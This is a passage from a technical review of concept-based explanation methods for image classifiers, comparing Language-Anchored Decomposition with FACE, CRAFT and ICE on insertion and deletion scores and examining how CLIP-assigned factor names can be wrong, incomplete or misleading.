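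With a linear head, the class score falls fastest when the factors that add the most to it are deleted first. Fel and colleagues proved in 2023 that four common importance scores are optimal for concept insertion and deletion at the last layer before the head. One of them, occlusion, measures how much the output changes when a factor is removed. C-Del as used here measures accuracy, which also depends on the scores of other classes, so this order may not be exactly the best for it.

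Sobol indices can give a worse deletion order because they ignore the sign of a contribution. Suppose three factors contribute 2.2, 1.0 and −1.5 points to the class score. Sobol indices rank the first factor highest, then the third, then the second. Deleting the first factor lowers their total contribution to −0.5, but deleting the third then raises it to 1.0. Ordering the factors by signed contribution would put the second factor next instead, and deleting it would lower the total to −1.5.

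The ranking probably doesn't explain most of ICE's poor result. Bhusal and colleagues seem to have ranked the factors of all three methods by Sobol index, and ICE still scored only 0.484 on deletion. But the gap between FACE and the named method is smaller, and a different ranking could easily change which of the two scores better.

### Results on other networks

Akash and colleagues repeated the ImageNet comparison on four more networks, without ICE. Each cell gives C-Ins, then C-Del.

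| Network | Language-Anchored Decomposition | FACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-8GF | 0.977, 0.953 | 0.977, 0.951 | 0.971, 0.940 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.975, 0.914 | 0.975, 0.952 | 0.971, 0.867 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.972, 0.867 | 0.974, 0.961 | 0.963, 0.861 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.962, 0.946 | 0.813, 0.781 | 0.805, 0.804 |

On RegNetY-8GF, FACE and the named method are practically tied. FACE leads on deletion with ResNet-152, and by much more with ResNeXt-50, where the gap of 0.094 is over twice that in the main ImageNet comparison. The preprint describes the gap as small in every case, which doesn't fit the ResNeXt-50 result. It also says the named method has the highest or joint highest C-Ins on every network, but FACE is ahead by 0.002 on ResNeXt-50.

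The named method has its clearest advantage on MobileNetV3-Large, where CRAFT and FACE become unstable. The standard deviation of C-Del across classes is 0.25 for CRAFT and 0.22 for FACE. Akash and colleagues suggest that small networks have little redundancy and that fixing S keeps the fit stable. Network size can't fully explain the instability, because Bhusal and colleagues had obtained a C-Del of 0.882 for FACE on MobileNetV2, another small network.

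Much of the damage happens before any factor is deleted. With all 25 factors in place, the rebuilt activations keep the right label for only 85.6% of the pictures with FACE and 83.9% with CRAFT, compared with 99.9% for the named method. A method that starts at 85.6% can lose at most 85.6 points of accuracy, so by the formula in the FACE paper its C-Del can't exceed about 0.82. FACE's 0.781 and CRAFT's 0.804 are close to their limits. If the preprint used this formula, then, both methods ranked their factors well on MobileNetV3 but failed to reproduce the activations. (FACE's 0.961 on ResNeXt-50 is slightly above the limit of 0.954 that the formula would set there, so the preprint's calculation may differ a little.)

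### From 10 to 100 factors

The named method's scores rise with the number of phrases, but so do the maximum possible scores. The table compares the results for ResNet-34 on ImageNet with the maximum for each number of factors, again using the formulas from the FACE paper.

| Factors | C-Ins | Maximum C-Ins | C-Del | Maximum C-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.860 | 0.909 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.962 |
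| 50 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.990 |

From 10 to 100 factors, C-Ins rises by 0.051 and its maximum rises by 0.045, so the higher maximum accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For C-Del, the rise from 10 to 25 factors is smaller than the rise in the maximum, and only the increase from 25 to 50 looks like a real gain.

More phrases didn't reliably improve the reconstruction either. The mean squared error was 1.477 with 10 phrases, 1.483 with 25, 1.543 with 50 and 1.382 with 100. If each longer list contained the shorter one and the algorithm found the best fit, adding phrases could never raise the error of the fit, because the new basis vectors could be given zero weight. Probably the longer lists didn't contain the shorter ones, or the algorithm stopped before finding the best fit.

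Akash and colleagues write that the gap between their method and FACE on deletion narrows as the number of concepts grows. They varied the number only for their own method, so the comparison sets 50 or 100 named factors against 25 unnamed ones. Bhusal and colleagues tried FACE with 5 to 50 factors and found that its scores rose sharply up to 25 and then levelled off. FACE might therefore gain little from using 50 factors instead of 25, but a fair comparison would use the same number for both methods. With 100 named factors, a reader would also have to read 100 phrases for one class.

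### Retinal photographs

The named method has a clear lead on retinal photographs. Akash and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 to sort images of the back of the eye, from the ODIR-5K collection, into four diseases and a healthy class. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the five classes, was 0.755. BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, supplied the phrase scores. Averaged over the four diseases, C-Del was 0.954 for the named method, 0.863 for FACE, 0.850 for CRAFT and 0.455 for ICE. All four methods scored the maximum of 0.980 on insertion, so a single factor from any of them was enough to restore the diagnosis.

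The preprint's explanation is that named factors suit signs of eye disease because these are small and confined to particular places, whereas the evidence in everyday photographs is spread over textures. But the retinal test also used a different network, a finer grid and far fewer classes, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

FACE's settings could also have affected the results. Bhusal and colleagues warn that the weight of its KL term needs tuning for each new data set, and FACE worked best with a far higher weight on four-class portraits than on ImageNet. The preprint doesn't give the weight used for the retinal photographs. If it was the ImageNet weight, FACE would have been at a disadvantage.

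Having few classes also affects C-Del directly. Once every factor is removed, the head receives only zeros and returns the class with the largest constant for every picture. Pictures of that class therefore regain their label at the end of the test, which tends to give the class a low score. This hardly affects an average over 1,000 classes, but with four classes, a single score of zero could lower the average to about 0.72. The effect may partly explain why FACE's C-Del was only 0.635 on the portraits, though Bhusal and colleagues attribute that score to decisions that rely on fewer features. In the retinal test, the class with the largest constant was probably the healthy one, which the average leaves out. The named method also scored highest on deletion for photographs of skin lesions, though every method scored much lower there.

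### Names, readers and replication

None of these scores measures the quality of the names. Akash and colleagues didn't measure cross-image consistency, count how often a phrase fits the region its map highlights, or test whether named factors help people understand a classifier. FACE has no user study either, so neither method in the closest comparison has user-study results.

CRAFT's husky task would be a good first test. One group could learn from FACE's crops, a second from the same crops with phrases added by a person, and a third from the named method's maps and phrases. All three would then predict the classifier's output for new pictures. The second group would show whether people benefit from language anchoring or just from having words to read. Crops without names helped people in CRAFT's study.

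Bhusal and colleagues published FACE in the peer-reviewed main track of NeurIPS 2025. The named method appeared as a preprint in July 2026, and it seems to have had no independent replication or detailed critique by early October. Akash and colleagues link to public code, so other researchers should be able to check the factor ranking and add the missing control with shuffled CLIP scores.

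## How can a named factor mislead?

The simplest way for a named factor to mislead is to have the wrong name. The reconstruction error, C-Ins and C-Del cannot detect this mistake.

### Exchanging two names

Suppose CLIP confuses two phrases and gives each one the scores that belong to the other. This exchanges two columns of S, while the list of phrases stays in its old order. If Π is the matrix that makes the exchange, the new scores are SΠ. Exchanging the same two columns of W gives

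(SΠ)(WΠ)ᵀ = SΠΠᵀWᵀ = SWᵀ,

because making the exchange twice restores the original order. WΠ therefore fits the confused scores exactly as well as W fits the correct ones. No other basis can fit them better, since exchanging its columns back would give a better fit to the original scores as well.

In the guitar example with perfect maps, the basis vectors were (3, 0) for "body" and (0, 3) for "neck". If CLIP marks the necks as "body" and the bodies as "neck", the algorithm learns (0, 3) for "body" and (3, 0) for "neck". The reconstruction is the same at every location, so the total squared error is still 4. In the close-up, where "neck" contributed 67%, the explanation now attributes that 67% to "body", with a map that peaks on the neck. Deleting the top factor still removes the same vector from the same locations, so the head's outputs are the same at every step, and C-Ins and C-Del don't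 change.

Both scores depend on the maps in S, and blurred or random maps could lower them. But they don't depend on which phrase goes with which map, an assignment that comes from CLIP alone.

A reader would notice if a map named "body" highlighted a guitar's neck, but other mistakes are harder to see. Akash and colleagues list both "maple neck" and "fretted scale" among their guitar phrases, and both belong on the neck. If CLIP swapped them, both maps would still look right. Even if it didn't, a map on the neck doesn't show that the classifier responds to maple rather than to frets or to the neck's long, thin shape. If the factor were just as strong on guitars with dark necks, "neck" would be a better name than "maple neck".

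### Does the classifier correct the names?

A phrase whose map doesn't fit the activations can drop out of the explanation, and Akash and colleagues expect this to reduce the effect of CLIP's known biases.

Fitting the activations can shrink a factor, but it doesn't test whether the factor's name is correct. In the exchange above, both basis vectors keep their length of 3. Suppose CLIP marked necks only under the phrase "stage lighting". That phrase would then get the full neck direction, (0, 3), because its map would fit the neck channel. A long basis vector shows that a map fits something the encoder represents, whether or not the phrase describes it.

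The method doesn't use CLIP to explain new photographs, so it would keep labeling necks "stage lighting" in every one. The factor's good cross-image consistency might make the wrong name more convincing.

### Skin lesions and a vision transformer

The preprint also describes two cases in which the named maps worked poorly. In the first, Akash and colleagues explained a ConvNeXt-Small network that sorts close-up photographs of skin lesions into seven classes with a balanced accuracy of 0.846. The named factors scored 0.980 on insertion but only 0.418 on deletion, although CRAFT and FACE did worse on deletion, scoring 0.366 and 0.254.

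The maps were concentrated at the edges of the lesions, except for basal cell carcinoma, where they mostly covered the lesion itself. For ordinary moles, "skin irregularity" and "irregular shape" formed a ring around the mole and left its pigmented centre blank. For melanoma, "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches" marked the margin and the skin beside it. Some of these names fit their locations, since an irregular shape does show at the border. "Fluid filled" is more doubtful, because it marked the rim of vascular lesions rather than the inside.

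Akash and colleagues attribute the low deletion score to the position of the maps. They argue that removing border factors leaves the texture inside the lesion untouched, so the classifier can still use it. But if they ran the deletion test as usual, the head received only what the remaining factors could rebuild, so any texture that none of the 25 factors captured was missing from the start. The evidence that preserved the label must then have been in the lower-ranked factors, perhaps under names that don't describe it. The low scores for CRAFT and FACE also suggest that the phrases aren't the only cause.

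A doctor might find "irregular shape" a sensible reason for a diagnosis even if the network relied mainly on the pigment inside. Akash and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and advise reading the maps as showing where the evidence is, not as complete clinical reasoning.

The second case was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and lets them all exchange information with one another. With named factors fitted to its patches for 500 ImageNet classes, accuracy and C-Ins were both 0.98, but C-Del was 0.02. The maps were diffuse. "Large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and "hunting stance" and "playful cubs" spread over an entire picture of a bear. Phrases about colour and texture, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, did better.

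Akash and colleagues warn that this C-Del isn't comparable with the scores for convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 makes its prediction from a separate vector, the class token, which collects information from all the patches. The test changed the patches but kept the original class token, so the network could still recognise the object after losing every named factor.

The same caveat applies to the high insertion score. A C-Del of 0.02 means that accuracy hardly fell at any stage of the deletion, so accuracy must already have been close to its full value before the insertion test added its first factor. Useless factors would also have scored about 0.98. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the named factors explain the prediction, though the maps do show that the factors were poor guides to position.

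One of the diffuse maps, for the phrase "cold blooded", marked the rock and water around a crocodile. Being cold-blooded isn't visible, so no region could be the right one, and a reader can't use the map to check such a name. The phrase still passed the filters, perhaps because CLIP associates it with pictures of reptiles.

### Evidence without a phrase

A factor's name can also be correct but incomplete. Suppose a third channel responds to the guitarist's hand, which is always on the neck. The four guitar locations then have activations (4, 0, 0), (0, 2, 2), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 4), but the only phrases are "body" and "neck". With perfect CLIP maps, the basis vector for "neck" becomes (0, 3, 3), where the last entry comes from the hand. If the head uses the hand channel and ignores the neck channel, deleting "neck" will still lower the class score, so the test will seem to confirm that the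 neck matters.

Evidence outside the named parts can mostly disappear from the reconstruction. Suppose the third channel responds to an amplifier instead, at a fifth location with activations (0, 0, 3). If CLIP scores both phrases 0 there, the reconstruction is empty at that location. Real CLIP scores are rarely that low. If each phrase scores 0.30 at its own part and 0.25 everywhere else, the amplifier channel gets a weight of about 1.0 under both "body" and "neck". The reconstruction then has about 0.5 in that channel at the amplifier, where the activation was 3, and about 0.6 at every guitar location, where there is no amplifier.

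Such gaps are probably common. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are usually incomplete, meaning the image contains information about the label that the concepts don't. As evidence, it notes that bottleneck models with automatically generated concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

A list of contributions could include an "unexplained" row to show how much is missing, as Interpretable Basis Decomposition does with its remainder. For a network with pooling and a linear head, the amount that the unreconstructed activations add to the class score is easy to calculate. The row would reveal the missing part of the amplifier but not the hand, because the reconstruction includes the hand under "neck".

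### Information leakage

The hidden hand resembles information leakage, a well-known problem in concept bottleneck models in which a concept's score contains information that doesn't belong to the concept. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, illustrate it with a model that classifies celebrities as male or female. The score for "young" could encode the name of a basketball team on the person's shirt. The label would be right, but an explanation that mentioned "young" would be misleading.

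One way to measure leakage is to train two simple classifiers to predict the label, one from the true values of the concepts and the other from the model's scores for them. The comparison starts with the concepts least related to the label and is repeated as more are added. If the scores predict the label better than the true values do, they must contain extra information about it. Leakage depends heavily on the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.41 for celebrity portraits in a model trained on human annotations, 0.53 in a label-free model based on CLIP, and 0.92 in a model that learned its concepts from Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from descriptions. For photographs of birds, the figures for the same three kinds of model were 0.10, 0.01 and 0.02.

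A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four bottleneck designs. One of them, ECBM, had almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an early fix that rounds each concept to yes or no before predicting the label, which leaves less room for hidden information. Espinosa Zarlenga argues instead that some leakage is useful when the concept list is incomplete. He recommends training the model to predict the label correctly even when a person supplies the true concept values, so that it learns to use them along with the extra information.

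In a test on birds with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the concepts. The larger model predicted the concepts almost as well as the restricted one, and on average 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were the same.

This is good evidence that a model can still use its named concepts sensibly when it has extra information. But the overlap in the largest weights doesn't show how much the 500 unnamed activations contribute together. They presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, which a list of the top concepts would leave unexplained. A model with these activations is more useful than the restricted one if its users know that the named list is partial.

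### How well does CLIP match phrases to pictures?

In the red-circle experiments, CLIP often matched part names to the wrong places. It is also unreliable at the easier task of deciding whether an attribute appears anywhere in the picture. Debole and colleagues compared CLIP's answers with existing annotations on three image collections. Precision is the share of CLIP's positive answers that were correct, and recall is the share of attributes present in the images that CLIP found. Both are averaged over concepts.

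| Collection | CLIP: precision | CLIP: recall | Grounding DINO: precision | Grounding DINO: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Celebrity portraits | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Computer-generated shapes | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The results for generated shapes are surprisingly poor, even though the attributes are as simple as colour and shape. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures are too unlike the models' training data. Grounding DINO was much better than CLIP on birds but not on portraits, so replacing CLIP with it wouldn't solve the problem for every kind of image.

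These figures don't translate directly into an error rate for named factors, because Language-Anchored Decomposition uses CLIP's scores without turning them into yes-or-no answers.

Debole and colleagues also found that a model can label images accurately even when its concept scores are inaccurate. On the generated shapes, a label-free model detected the target object, a red pill, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, although its concept scores matched the true concepts poorly.

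### Random words can work as well

Even meaningless words can support accurate predictions. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested a common way of helping CLIP classify pictures, which is to add descriptions to the class name, as in "a waffle, which has a round shape". Across eight image datasets, descriptions from GPT-3 raised average accuracy from 57.34% to 58.56%. Random words and characters, such as "foot loud", raised it to 58.57% when used instead. The gain seems to have come from averaging over many versions of the text rather than from what the descriptions meant.

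The class name stayed in the text, so CLIP could recognise a waffle without the description. Language-Anchored Decomposition tries to keep the class name out of its phrases, so another experiment is more relevant to it. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to score bird photographs against a list of phrases, then trained a linear classifier on the scores alone. Random words did as well as GPT-3's descriptions when the list had 512 phrases, but much worse when it had 64.

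Yan and colleagues explain this geometrically. We can locate a point in a room by measuring its position along any three perpendicular directions, whatever we call them. CLIP's image vector in this experiment has 512 entries, and the vectors for random texts are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the scores for 512 random texts can preserve almost all the information in the picture.

The remedy was to choose fewer, better phrases. Using 32 selected attributes, a model classified 200 bird species with 60.3% accuracy, compared with 65.2% using 312 attributes. In 2025, Debole and colleagues found that list length had a similar effect. When they restricted several bottleneck models to the standard bird attributes, accuracy fell below the published results, some of which used up to ten thousand generated concepts. They suggest that a longer list preserves more information about the label even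 if its concepts mean nothing.

Language-Anchored Decomposition uses 25 phrases, fewer than the 64 at which random words did worse. But its task is easier in one respect, because it explains one class at a time and a single factor is often enough to restore the label. We can therefore learn little about the phrases from its accuracy of 1.000.

### Right name, wrong place

Named concepts often respond to the wrong part of a picture. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a model whose heat map for the concept "gray forehead" marked a bird's underside. Removing the head from the picture lowered the concept's probability only from 86.4% to 82.7%, so the model was evidently using something else.

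They measured this on bird images with labeled body parts. For each concept, they drew a box of fixed size around the peak of its heat map and counted a success if the box contained the right part. Across eight networks, success rates ranged from 11.7 to 26.2% for an ordinary bottleneck model and from 12.0 to 32.3% for a label-free one. Their own model, which predicts concepts from separate locations instead of pooled activations, reached 42.4 to 70.5%.

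Part of this gain could come from the heat maps, because the older models needed a separate technique to produce them and the new one did not. A second test, in which Huang and colleagues blacked out the relevant part of each bird, is more convincing. The complete model lost much more accuracy on the affected concepts than a version without the alignment steps, which suggests that the complete model relied more on those parts.

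The result gives some support to fitting named factors at separate locations, as Language-Anchored Decomposition does. However, each location in a late layer also receives information from the surrounding picture, so a peak on the neck doesn't prove that the neck caused it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) proposes a complementary test: change the picture everywhere except at the relevant part, and a concept that depends only on that part should keep its score. For guitars, this would mean covering the background and body and checking whether the "maple neck" coefficient stays the same.

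### The pictures behind a name

A name can also depend on the pictures used to assign it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene classifier with two annotated collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 channels very different labels depending on the collection. It labeled one channel "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

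TCAV's concept vectors were just as unstable. Across 32 concepts, the two collections' vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, so they were almost perpendicular. Yet each vector recognised its concept reasonably well within its own collection. Two vectors can therefore both identify "ceiling" in a test and still lead to different explanations of the classifier.

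Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a classifier with pictures similar to those it was trained on. This is easy with Language-Anchored Decomposition, which needs photographs of the class but no annotations. However, it uses an image-text model in place of the annotated collection, and the choice of that model is another source of variation. Debole and colleagues found in 2025 that the concepts a bottleneck model confused with each other depended on which model had supplied its labels. Repeating the decomposition with a second version of CLIP would show which basis vectors change direction when the source of the names changes.

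### Do people check a name?

Readers may look less closely at the map when a factor is called "maple neck" than when it is called "Factor 7", because the phrase seems to explain what the factor means, while the number clearly leaves them to work it out. This risk is plausible, particularly when the phrase matches what they would expect the classifier to use.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested only part of this question by asking 125 people to find named concepts in pictures and predict a classifier's output. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in a picture when they had eight to look for, and 56.8% when they had 32. Most preferred a limit of 32 concepts or fewer. A list of 25 phrases is within that limit but long enough for people to make many mistakes.

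Participants predicted the output correctly 64.8% of the time with explanations that used eight named concepts, and 60.0% of the time with explanations made of example pictures. Individual results varied widely, so names offered little or no clear advantage. The study didn't compare names with numbers for the same factors or test whether participants noticed a false name.

An experiment could test directly whether names mislead by swapping some of them. One group would see maps with the correct names, a second would see the same maps with some names swapped, and a third would see them with numbers instead of names. If the second group accepted the false names and predicted the classifier's output less well than the third, the false names would have been worse than no names.
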